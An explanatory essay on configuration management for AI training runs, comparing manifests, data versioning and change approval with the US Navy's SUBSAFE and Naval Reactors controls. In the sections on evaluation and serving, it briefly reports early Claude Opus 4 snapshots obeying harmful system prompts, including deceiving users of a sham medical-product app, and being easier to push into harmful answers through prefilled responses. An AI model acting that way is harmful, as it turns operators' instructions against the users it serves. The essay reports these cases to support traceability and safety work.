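# Configuration management and change control for AI training code, data and checkpoints

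## What configuration management is and what it covers in an AI training run

Configuration management means keeping an accurate record of what a system consists of and changing the system only through reviewed, recorded steps. Engineers rely on it for spacecraft, submarines and reactor plants, where a wrong part can go unnoticed for years. The problem is worse for a large AI model, because the finished product is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which documents, scoring rules or late fixes went into it.

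If a language model starts to misbehave a year after its release, anyone investigating the cause needs a record of exactly which model users were reaching and what instructions it was deployed with. The record must also cover the training runs that produced the model, including the data they used and the rules that scored its attempts. Finally, it must show what had changed since the last version that behaved well, and who agreed to the change.

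A mild version of this has already happened. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional writing style named "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. A reward signal meant to mark good answers had accidentally favored creature metaphors, and a feedback loop in training spread them to other styles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the style in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though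 it never launched with the Nerdy style. An explanation like this draws on several kinds of records, including usage by style, the reward used in each run, and the date the next run began.

### The standard functions

The main standards agree closely on what configuration management involves. *Quality management* (2017), the International Organization for Standardization's guideline ISO 10007, lists planning, identification, change control, status accounting and audit. The engineering society SAE International publishes the EIA-649 family, which has the same five under slightly different names. SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements For Defense Contracts* (2014) applies them to hardware and software, and its *Configuration Management Standard* (2019) is a later revision of the parent document. IEEE (2012), the electrical and computer engineers' association, covers software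 and systems of any type in standard 828, which adds builds and releases to the list. IEEE made that standard inactive in 2023, an administrative step for standards that go ten years without a revision, and has authorized a project to write a new one.

In planning, people decide who does what. The next step is identification, in which they choose which parts of the system to track, give each a unique name and record its attributes. A *configuration item* is a part that people identify, version and change only by a set procedure. A *baseline* is an approved, fixed description of all the configuration items at one moment, and later changes refer back to it. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook describes four baselines for a project, from the first statement of what the system must do to the state in which it flies.

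Change control is the procedure for altering a baseline. ISO divides it into documenting the need for a change, evaluating the change, deciding whether to make it, and implementing and verifying it. At NASA, a board makes the decision. Its chair has authority over changes to the project, and its members can commit the teams they represent. NASA also distinguishes a change from a waiver, a documented agreement to let a project miss a requirement. A waiver does not alter the baseline, so anyone who reads only the baseline will wrongly believe the system meets the requirement.

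*Status accounting* records the current approved configuration, earlier ones, and the status of each proposed change and waiver. A *configuration audit* then checks the system as built against its records and requirements. NASA's software handbook divides this into a functional audit, which checks whether the software meets its documented requirements, and a physical audit, which checks whether the delivered software matches the version described in its documentation. According to NASA, the physical audit can be as simple as checking that a release contains every item it should, in the correct version. The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, depends on the same functions.

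Knight Capital, a US stock broker, lost over $460 million in 2012 because it lacked some fairly simple controls of this kind. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new order-routing code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

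When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares without retesting Power Peg, so the old function no longer stopped once an order was filled. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

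Knight had no written procedure for deploying code to this router and did not require a second person to check the deployment. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. A current record of the code on each server would also have shown staff which one differed, giving them less reason to change the other seven.

### Version control and testing

Version control is only one part of configuration management, though people often treat the two as the same. A version-control tool such as Git stores successive versions of files, including bad changes, and lets a user compare or restore them. In NASA's list of features to look for in configuration management software, version control is one of nineteen entries. Even if Knight had kept its new code in a well-managed repository, the eighth server would still have run the old code. Many software teams add a rule that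 a second person must approve each change before it enters the main copy. That rule is a form of change control, and the tool enforces it. Enforced this way, it covers only what is in the repository, which in machine learning often leaves out datasets, saved models and settings typed in when launching the run.

People also confuse configuration management with testing. A test checks whether a system behaves well, while configuration management checks that the system now running is the one somebody tested. Either can fail even when the other is done perfectly. Any test of Knight's new code would have passed on the seven servers that had received it. A developer could have kept a perfect record of the reward signal behind the goblins and still released a model with that problem, because the record would only have made the cause faster to find.

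Testing a model and checking its training inputs work best together, because the inputs can help explain a problem that testing reveals. Anthropic gives an example in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model). Testers found that early versions would often obey plainly harmful instructions in the system prompt, the top-level text that a developer places ahead of a conversation. While investigating, staff discovered that they had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic does not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several different changes to the training.

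### The stages of training and their configuration items

Developers train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. The *data mixture* is the set of sources for those documents, with the share, order and repetition of each. Configuration items in pretraining include the exact version of each source used, the filters that cleaned it, the mixture, the training code, the run's settings, and the machines and software libraries it ran on.

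Configuration items can be described in more or less detail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a system specification whose pretraining entry gives the total computation and names the data as "CommonCrawl web text". This is only an illustration, and it is enough for a reader who wants the general idea, but an investigator would need more detail. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes hallucinated details from a fictional scenario, including a factory-farming company named Jones Foods that had supposedly helped to train it. Staff attributed this to roughly 150,000 transcripts from one of Anthropic's own published experiments, which had entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. An entry that listed only "web text" would not have shown that those transcripts were in the data.

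During training, the code saves *checkpoints*. Each checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) at that point, and often of the optimizer's state (the running quantities the training algorithm uses to compute its next update). Developers test checkpoints, and they restart crashed runs and start new models from them, so each one needs its own name and a record of where it came from.

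*Post-training* covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A task with its tools and scoring is an *RL environment*, and the *grader* is the code or model that scores an attempt and sets the reward. The configuration items are the fine-tuning datasets, the environments, the graders and the weight given to each reward. If a grader is a model, its checkpoint and prompt are also configuration items. Graders are easy to leave off the list because no part of them ships to users, but the goblins came from a grader.

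*Evaluation* means measuring one or, usually, many checkpoints with sets of questions and simulated situations. The configuration items are the test set, the prompts and tools around the model, the scoring method and, most importantly, the identity of the checkpoint. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model acted as the back end of a medical-advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 complied in almost every case, while the final model did so at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. A score recorded without its checkpoint could belong to either. Evaluation also depends on the pretraining record. Because those 150,000 transcripts were in the data, Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably use evaluations related to that experiment on Claude Opus 4.

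The last item is the *serving system*, which is everything between the weights and the user. It includes the code that runs the model, the numerical precision of its arithmetic, the routing of requests, the system prompt and the safety classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. These can make the same weights more or less safe. Anthropic reports that harmful answers were easier to get from Claude Opus 4 when the person asking could write the first words of the model's response. Developers could do this through Anthropic's programming interface, but users of its chat app could not, so someone who knew only the model's name could not tell how exposed it was.

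### A manifest for one run

A *manifest* is a file that lists every input to a run with its version and hash. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes it. The manifest below is an invented example for a fine-tuning run over 40 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Line | Entry | What a later reader can establish |
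|---|---|---|
| Run | ft-031, started March 4, 40 billion tokens | Which fixes came too late to reach this run |
| Data hashes | web v12: 7c1e…a9; code v5: 03bf…4d; dialogue v8: e62a…10; refusals v2: 91d0…7f | Whether a file in the archive today is the file the model trained on |
| Mixture weights | web 0.50; code 0.30; dialogue 0.15; refusals 0.05 | How much of the training each source supplied and, given its size, how often it repeated |
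| Code commit | 4be81c2, no unsaved edits | The exact text of the training code, and that nobody altered it by hand before launch |
| Random seed | 20731 | The starting point for the random choices, such as the order in which examples arrived |
| Hardware and libraries | 512 accelerators of one type; driver and library versions | Whether two runs might differ because of the machines rather than the data |
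| Parent checkpoint | base-07, step 480,000: 5d3a…c8 | Which model this one started from, and so whose manifest to read next |
| Approval | Change request 212, March 2, with names and reasons | Who agreed to the run, and what they believed they were agreeing to |

Some lines can be combined to calculate how many times the model saw a source, which is the source's weight multiplied by the length of the run and divided by the source's size. If the dialogue set holds 1.5 billion tokens, that gives 0.15 × 40 ÷ 1.5, or four passes. The hashes are useful only if somebody also kept the files, because a dataset can't be rebuilt from its hash. Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result, because large runs can diverge on different hardware.

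The parent line makes *traceability* possible, which is the ability to follow a finished system back to the exact inputs, changes and approvals that produced it. A reader can go from ft-031 to the manifest of base-07, and from there to whatever base-07 started from. If a model's manifest is missing, nothing built from that model can be traced back past it.

The approval line is the only one that a version-control tool would not produce by itself, and Anthropic's forgotten dataset is a good argument for including it. If a dataset is left out of a run by mistake, the run's manifest is still accurate because it lists only what went in. The omission becomes visible only when somebody compares the manifest with an approved baseline of what should have gone in.

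Keeping all these records takes work, though some of them already exist. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that developers could tell governments about a large run in advance with little extra burden, because they already know when, where and how they will conduct it. The information he lists includes the dates, the expected computation and a description of the pretraining data. File hashes and signed approvals are much more detailed, and his argument does not show that developers already have them.

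### Safety claims and safety cases

A *safety claim* is a statement that a particular system meets a specified safety condition, for example that a model will not help a user build a nerve agent. It applies to the system somebody examined, under the conditions they assumed.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in nearly the same terms but adds the word "defensible". The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which it holds.

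Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue that the system is in fact safe enough, and that it is not sufficient to show that the developer followed a good process. On this view, even a complete set of manifests is not a safety case. Configuration records are relevant to the scope of the argument, which covers one specified system, with its training, safeguards and access rules. Somebody has to be able to check that the model answering users today is still that system.

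## How the US Navy controls changes to submarines and reactor plants

The US Navy has long had to make the same kind of check on its submarines, which serve for decades while shipyard workers repeatedly cut into them, replace parts and close them up again. After each job, the Navy has to decide whether the submarine still matches what it certified as safe to dive. Its method dates from 1963, when a nearly new submarine sank and the Navy had ultrasonic test results for only a small part of the piping that may have failed.

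### The loss of USS Thresher

On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy responded by setting up SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), delivered to Congress, gives the Navy's account of what went wrong. Sullivan was then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

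Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. Brazing joins pipes with a melted filler metal, and a joint can look sound from the outside even if the filler hasn't spread all the way through it. During the boat's last shipyard period, inspectors checked 145 of the joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only to the extent that it didn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard. Sullivan extrapolates that the whole boat may have had more than 400 bad joints.

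That figure is rough. Fourteen percent of 145 is only about 20 joints, and even a random sample of 145 would be consistent with anything from about 250 to 600 bad joints in total. The schedule may also have influenced which joints the inspectors reached. Thresher went to sea without ultrasonic results for the other 2,855 or so joints.

The exact cause of the sinking is unknown. The Navy believes that one or more joints failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes. Only the joint failure was a hidden fault in workmanship that more inspection results could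 have exposed. The other failures had more to do with the boat's design.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. From the start, the program had rules for designing submarines, certifying them and keeping their certification valid. The Navy changed these rules 37 times over the next eleven years and collected them in a manual in 1974. That manual still held the program's formal requirements when Sullivan testified.

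### The certification boundary and controlled material

SUBSAFE aims to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will keep seawater out and can recover if it floods. Its rules apply inside the *certification boundary*, which the Navy defines in the manual and draws on diagrams in Boundary Books. According to NASA (2002), which studied the program for ideas to use in human spaceflight, the boundary includes the pressure hull and its supporting structure, systems that contain or touch seawater, and systems the crew would need to recover from flooding. Auditors have treated the trash disposal unit as a critical component, alongside cuts in the pressure hull.

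Applying strict rules only to parts inside a boundary makes the rules practical, because the Navy doesn't have to apply them to things like bunks and coffee machines. Where the Navy draws the boundary also affects safety, since the rules don't protect a part wrongly left outside. The Navy has redrawn the boundary at least once, after it improved the submarines' ability to recover from flooding and tightened its process for identifying materials.

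Within the boundary, workers may use only controlled material, meaning parts and metal whose identity the Navy can establish at every step. Bolts made of different alloys can look identical, so control begins with the purchase contract, which has to state the right requirements. It continues through inspection on arrival, marking, storage and handling until installation. The organization that installs a part is responsible for using the correct one, even if the mistake began with a supplier or a warehouse.

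NASA found that staff at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine tested incoming material for use inside the boundary, and fully analyzed its composition if the material was critical enough. The Navy also ran an online database where workers could look up a part's markings just before installing it.

### Objective quality evidence

SUBSAFE depends on two kinds of documents. The first is drawings and system diagrams, which describe what the submarine should be and correspond to the baseline in any configuration management system. The Navy keeps them current for as long as the submarine is in service. The second is *objective quality evidence*, the records of the work itself, such as weld forms, inspection results, pressure tests and approved exceptions. The Navy also keeps these for the life of the submarine.

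NASA defines objective quality evidence as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or words, that rests on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. *UFC 4-390-01* (2003), a Defense Department manual for certifying pressure test facilities on shore, uses almost the same definition and adds that the evidence must refer to specific requirements or characteristics. An experienced welder's assurance that a weld is good would not qualify, but a signed form giving the inspection result and the standard the weld had to meet would.

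Sullivan says that the Navy can't certify work that lacks this evidence, however good the work is and whoever did it. Even a perfect weld can't be certified if its form is lost. The rule makes sense because the Navy can't tell that weld from a bad one by looking at it, just as it couldn't tell good joints from bad ones for most of the joints on Thresher.

### Certifying a new submarine

Certification covers design, material, fabrication and testing. The Navy writes SUBSAFE requirements into the construction contract, and the shipbuilder gathers evidence as the work goes on. Independent reviewers check the evidence. The shipbuilder and the government office that supervises it then each formally state that the work complies.

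The program manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, presents the complete package to the certifying official. Representatives of two other organizations must attend and agree: the technical authority, which owns the requirements, and the safety office, which runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. Any participant can stop the process until the Navy has resolved a problem. Approval at this stage allows only sea trials, and a second review follows before the boat can operate without restrictions.

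The separation prevents the program manager, who has the most to gain from relaxing a requirement, from doing so alone. NASA thought it also made the program fairly resistant to budget pressure, because the Navy can't operate a submarine without certification.

The Navy starts protecting a submarine's certified condition before the boat is finished. Starting with a component's first pre-test inspection, anyone who disturbs that component has to use *re-entry control*, the procedure for work on parts that have already passed their checks. This requirement applies until the boat leaves service.

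### One repair inside the boundary

Suppose a submarine arrives at Portsmouth for a long overhaul and one of its seawater valves needs replacing. The steps in this example follow the procedures NASA observed there.

Most of the planning happens before the submarine reaches the shipyard. A central planning group writes the technical instructions, drawing on the SUBSAFE manual and the maintenance standards for that class of submarine. The Navy wants all the instructions for the first sixty days written, reviewed and authorized before the submarine arrives, so that people have time to notice mistakes. Because the valve is inside the boundary, replacing it could change the approved configuration, so the shipyard has to open a re-entry.

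The paperwork for this is simple. Under the version for shore facilities in *UFC 4-390-01*, each form covers only one system and takes the next serial number from a log. A revised form keeps the number, gains a letter and goes in front of the original. Anyone reading the log can then notice if a form or a revision has disappeared.

Workers check the markings on the new valve, remove the old one and fit the replacement. They record the welding, the weld inspection and the pressure test. The people who authorize, do and certify the job must all sign, so that an investigator who finds a fault years later can identify them.

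If a measurement falls slightly outside its limit, the shipyard can redo the work or ask for a *departure from specification*, an approved exception to a requirement. The technical authority, or an office to which it has formally delegated such decisions within set limits, identifies the risk and then decides. Sullivan says that the Navy treats these approvals as exceptions rather than the norm. The approval becomes part of the objective quality evidence, so anyone who consults the valve's file can see that the valve misses a requirement and who accepted the departure.

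Before the shipyard can close the re-entry, reviewers use the evidence to confirm that:

- someone authorized and planned the work
- the workers followed the specified instructions
- an independent party has checked that the work documents and certifications are complete
- the test documents are accurate and complete
- every certification connected with the re-entry is correct and present

At Portsmouth, the quality assurance office gives the final signature. Before workers flood the dry dock, every shop must also certify that it has finished the work needed for that step, unless the technical offices have waived it with management's approval.

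After a long overhaul, a submarine needs new evidence only for what the work disturbed, because the old evidence still covers the rest. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE, certifies the shipyard's work to the fleet command that operates the submarine. The fleet command must confirm that the parts the shipyard didn't work on still meet their requirements before it reinstates the whole boat's certification.

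This arrangement saves work, but it depends on knowing which parts of the boat a repair affects. Replacing a valve doesn't alter a weld at the other end of the boat, whereas further training can alter every weight in an AI model, which makes it much harder to tell which earlier test results are still valid.

A repair like this one returns the submarine to its approved configuration. Changing that configuration requires a separate process, called a ship alteration. According to NASA, this process covers any change to the ship or its equipment that affects the design, material, number, location or relationship of the parts of an assembly. The process is basically the same for a new grade of bolt as for a new weapon system, although a weapon system takes more work.

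Parts can also stop meeting their certified condition without anyone touching them, because metal corrodes and seals wear out. The Navy therefore requires inspections and tests of critical equipment, with set intervals and limits. If a submarine misses these inspections or tests, the Navy can forbid it to submerge unless headquarters approves a waiver.

### What the auditors check

SUBSAFE has two kinds of audit. In a *certification audit*, auditors examine one submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They spot-check the evidence across all the SUBSAFE work, inspect a sample of the installed equipment, and trace at least three critical components through their records in depth.

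In SUBSAFE, a *functional audit* examines an organization. NASA's software handbook uses the same term for an audit of a product. SUBSAFE's auditors review a shipyard's policies and procedures and watch work in progress. They also audit engineering offices, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters.

The certification audit covers only a sample of the work, so headquarters also needs the functional audit. Three well-documented valves suggest that the hundreds nobody examined are also sound only if the same people did the work in the same way. For overhauls of less than six months, headquarters does no certification audit. The shipyard's quality assurance staff and the fleet command audit the work instead, and headquarters relies on its functional audits to find out whether their checks work.

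### How Naval Reactors controls plant design

Naval Reactors, a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for reactor plants from design to disposal. SUBSAFE doesn't cover the reactor. NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors in the second part of the same exercise. At the time, Naval Reactors oversaw 103 reactors and had about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers. Its director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years.

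Naval Reactors keeps its requirements in a controlled set of technical manuals and specifications, which it updates with lessons from operation. By 2003 it had over 5,400 reactor-years of experience. It also encourages staff to write "Why?" documents, which give the reasons for technical decisions. These are useful when an engineer wants to remove a feature decades later, after everyone who remembers its purpose has retired.

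A change to a reactor plant typically starts as a written recommendation from one of the contractors that run the program's two laboratories or buy its equipment. The laboratories must reach their own conclusions without first agreeing on them with headquarters. Experts in all the related disciplines review the recommendation, and its author must include any dissenting opinion and the reasons for not following it.

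At headquarters, one engineer is responsible for the reply, and asks interested colleagues for comments, writes a response and circulates it to everyone who must agree to it. Each reviewer has to decide whether the action is satisfactory in their own discipline and whether it is suitable overall. The director receives a copy on pink paper at the same time and can put any letter on hold. If the reviewers can't agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director either decides or asks for more analysis.

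If the action changes a lot during these discussions, the author has to go back to the people who have already agreed and tell them what is different, or circulate the letter again. Otherwise an organization could easily collect signatures for one change and then make another.

Nobody can take an action by email, and a telephone conversation counts as official only after someone puts it in writing. For sudden equipment problems, engineers can skip the technical letter, but they still need a written record and all the required reviews.

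A shipyard or crew has little room to alter a plant on its own. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director of Naval Reactors in 2003, insisted that people follow procedures strictly and, if conditions didn't match a procedure, stop work until engineers had revised it. But Naval Reactors expects shipyards and contractors to object if they think a decision from headquarters is technically wrong.

SUBSAFE depends on a compliance office independent of the program managers, whereas Naval Reactors manages its own programs and wants every engineer to be responsible for safety. Its safety section has an equal voice but no special veto. This arrangement could make Naval Reactors too confident in its own judgment, so it posts staff at shipyards, audits the work and encourages dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, also reviews its safety analyses for new plant designs.

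### The loss record

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years, according to Sullivan. From the start of SUBSAFE to his testimony in 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, so Sullivan says that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. He also says that the evidence indicates a cause that the program would not have prevented.

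At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen boats in those forty years, so the drop is much too large to be luck. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Sullivan excludes Scorpion partly for how it sank but counts all sixteen earlier non-combat losses, including any that SUBSAFE would not have prevented either. The improvement is still very large if Scorpion is counted.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from better record-keeping. The Navy also changed its design requirements, inspections, control of materials and training, and the fleet moved from diesel to nuclear boats. No group of submarines received the new designs but kept the old record-keeping, and there was at most one loss, which is too few to compare boats with better and worse records.

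Counting losses would not have detected the SUBSAFE program's serious decline in the 1980s, because no certified submarine sank in that period. Audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and SUBSAFE components suffered a number of incidents and breakdowns. A senior review group found that past success had made people complacent. They were beginning to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, and they were lax about parts of the submarine's configuration.

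Minor failures are more informative because there are so many of them. Naval Reactors requires reports on any deviation from normal operating conditions, including mistakes in training. NASA describes a 1991 review in which the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, read over 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from nine reactors on land. The events were typically insignificant, such as blown fuses and loose wires, and Naval Reactors had reviewed them thoroughly. This is decent evidence that people were reporting small problems, though it can't show how many large ones they prevented.

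### When the records are false

Objective quality evidence is reliable only if the person recording it is honest. Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness, its ability to withstand a blow without cracking. According to the US Department of Justice, which settled with the company in 2020, the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel over about three decades. Much of the steel had failed its tests, but the records showed that it had passed.

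A reviewer looking for a missing form or signature would have had little chance of catching this fraud. It surfaced in 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards and other discrepancies in the foundry's records. The cards were original records, closer to the actual test than the certificates that customers received.

Traceability was still useful afterwards. The Justice Department reported that the Navy had taken extensive steps to keep the affected submarines safe, and that monitoring the substandard parts would add to its maintenance costs. The Navy can monitor particular parts only if it knows which submarines they went into. Without that knowledge, it would have had to suspect every submarine that might contain the foundry's steel.

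In September 2024, Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, one of the two yards that build the Navy's nuclear submarines, disclosed that some of its welders had knowingly violated welding procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers. USNI News, which first reported the story, described the affected parts as non-critical, so this is not evidence that anyone breached the SUBSAFE boundary. It does show that a signed form doesn't prove a weld is sound. If records link each weld to its welder, investigators can find the suspect welds and inspect them again.

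Both cases suggest that checking paperwork against other paperwork is not enough. Somebody occasionally has to retest the steel or inspect the weld, and SUBSAFE's certification audits include some inspection of installed equipment. AI developers need an equivalent technical check that a training record matches the run it describes.

### What certification covers and what it leaves out

SUBSAFE certification covers only flooding and recovery. Separate programs and organizations deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and the Navy has another certification for deep-diving vehicles and for the chambers through which divers leave a submarine. Sullivan presents this narrow focus as deliberate. The program does not aim to ensure that a submarine can carry out its mission, though he calls that a side benefit.

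The crew must also pass its own tests near the end of an overhaul, because certifying the equipment does not establish that the crew can use it. The crew then practices running the boat at the pier, cut off from outside contact, before taking it to sea for trials.

When NASA visited in 2002, the Navy was building the Virginia class, its first submarines to steer and dive mainly by computer, and had to work out a basis for certifying the control software. A team studied how the software interacted with systems inside the SUBSAFE boundary and wrote ten rules for functions such as flood control and emergency surfacing. The overarching rule was that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

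## Versioning training data and its mixture

Training data is the closest equivalent in AI to the Navy's controlled material. A developer who learns that a document was wrong, private or planted by an attacker needs to know which models trained on it, how often and when, much as the Navy needed to know which submarines contained the Tacoma foundry's steel. But a large model trains on billions of documents that software has already filtered, cut up and shuffled.

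### What the record has to fix

Two teams can both train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and end up with very different data, depending on how they filter and deduplicate it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) prepared web data for its family of open models of the same name. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Simple rules about spam, length, repetition and language removed 84.6 percent of them, and removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion. Together, these steps removed about 96 percent of the documents before the team settled the final mixture.

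To reproduce a data mixture, someone needs:

- the exact snapshot of each source
- the code that filtered and deduplicated it, with its settings
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number
- the sampling weights
- the random seed
- the order in which the model received the batches

Small choices in the filtering code can affect what a model learns. When the Olmo pipeline found several near-copies of a page, it kept the one Common Crawl had saved most recently. Keeping the oldest would have given the model older facts. The pipeline also searched for near-copies separately within 32 portions of the data, so two near-copies could both survive if they were in different portions.

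Some of the filters were AI models. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 helped identify PDFs that contained private information, so their versions and prompts belong in the record too.

### Finding the documents between two training steps

A *data loader* is the part of the training code that fetches text and passes it to the model. A deterministic data loader always produces the same text in the same order when given the same files and settings.

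*Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows how such a loader works in OLMo-core, the library the Olmo team uses for pretraining. The training data consists of long files of token IDs. OLMo-core cuts these files into sequences of equal length, numbers the sequences, and shuffles those numbers with a random-number generator that starts from the seed. At each training step, the loader takes the next slice of the shuffled list, called a batch.

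A computer's random numbers come from a fixed formula, so the same seed and the same number of sequences give the same shuffled list every time. An investigator can find out what a model was trained on in steps 401 to 500 by rebuilding the list, taking the slices for those steps and looking up each sequence in its file. If the file's hash matches the one in the manifest, its text is the same as in the recorded version. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one, so the investigator also needs an index of where each document begins and ends.

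A step number may not show how much data a run has processed, because developers sometimes change the batch size during the run. OLMo-core therefore saves the number of tokens processed with each checkpoint and uses it to calculate where to resume. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, which loads the same data in a different training library, needs even less saved information because it can calculate which text belongs to a step from the seed, the step number and the portion of the data assigned to each machine.

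OLMo-core also saves a fingerprint of the dataset with each checkpoint. If the fingerprint has changed when a run restarts, the loader stops with an error unless a user has switched this off. According to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.numpy_dataset*, the fingerprint depends only on the files' names and sizes and a few settings, not on the files' contents. Every token takes up the same number of bytes, so replacing a document with another of the same length in tokens wouldn't change the fingerprint.

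This check can still catch a missing or shortened file. Hashing the contents at every restart would mean reading more than ten terabytes for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's. A practical compromise is to hash each file's contents once, when the software first writes it, and check the hash before an important run or during an investigation.

### Changing one weight

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or 100,000 in total. It uses three sources, and somebody proposes raising the weight of dialogue from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowering the weight of web pages by 0.05.

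| Source | Sequences available | Old weight | Old number of passes | New weight | New number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 700,000 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Code | 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue | 5,000 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.15 | 3 |

The model now trains on every dialogue three times instead of twice. Steps 401 to 500 use positions 40,001 to 50,000 in the shuffled list, which now contain about 1,500 dialogue sequences instead of about 1,000.

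The change also alters the order of the code sequences, although code's weight is the same. Suppose the loader numbers the web sequences first, then code, then dialogue. Code used to begin at number 70,001 and now begins at 65,001. The seed still shuffles each number to the same position, so every code sequence moves to a different position in the list. Someone who compares the two models to measure the effect of the extra dialogue is therefore also comparing two orders of code. The reordering probably has a small effect, but only the record would show that it happened.

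If the team makes the change after step 500 instead of before the run, the model trains on the dialogue two and a half times. The manifest must then record both mixture weights and the step at which the second took effect.

After the main pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They compared their final mixture for this stage with one that had more math, code and worked reasoning. The alternative raised the average math score from 57.3 to 60.8 but lowered the score for answering general questions from 73.1 to 65.9. Anyone approving a new mixture weight therefore needs to see results for other abilities as well as the one it is meant to improve.

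### The open records of Olmo 3 and Marin

Ai2 publishes the data for Olmo 3 as Dolma 3. The table shows the main pretraining mixture. The last column is the number of tokens in the mixture divided by the number available.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
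| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Math web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

This table is more detailed than anything most closed developers publish, but it isn't enough to reproduce the data. The average of 0.55 passes over web pages combines very different rates for good and bad pages. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In one example, it discarded the worst 40 percent of pages. The team also stopped the larger Olmo 3 model's main pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens, short of the full 5.93 trillion.

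Ai2 fills in most of these gaps by releasing the data-processing code, the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints. It also explains how it chose the mixture weights, which was by training many tiny models on different mixtures and using their scores to predict which mixture would work best. The first round used an older public dataset because the new web data wasn't ready, and the team expected the results to carry over to the new data. That assumption belongs in the approval record because someone may need to revisit it.

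The released mixtures are reconstructions of what the team sampled during training. Ettinger and colleagues say the mixtures include every token the models trained on. This is probably good enough for most research, but an investigator would rather have a list that the data loader wrote during the run.

*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin, a Stanford project, as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments, settings and training logs. The project says it also documents its mistakes, and that it does all this in real time.

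Marin's *Executor framework* describes the software behind this. An experiment consists of connected steps, such as tokenizing text and training on the result. Each step saves its output in a location whose name contains a hash of the step's settings and of everything it depends on. If someone changes a filter's threshold, the filtered data and the output of every later step that uses it get new locations, so the old and new versions can't silently overwrite each other.

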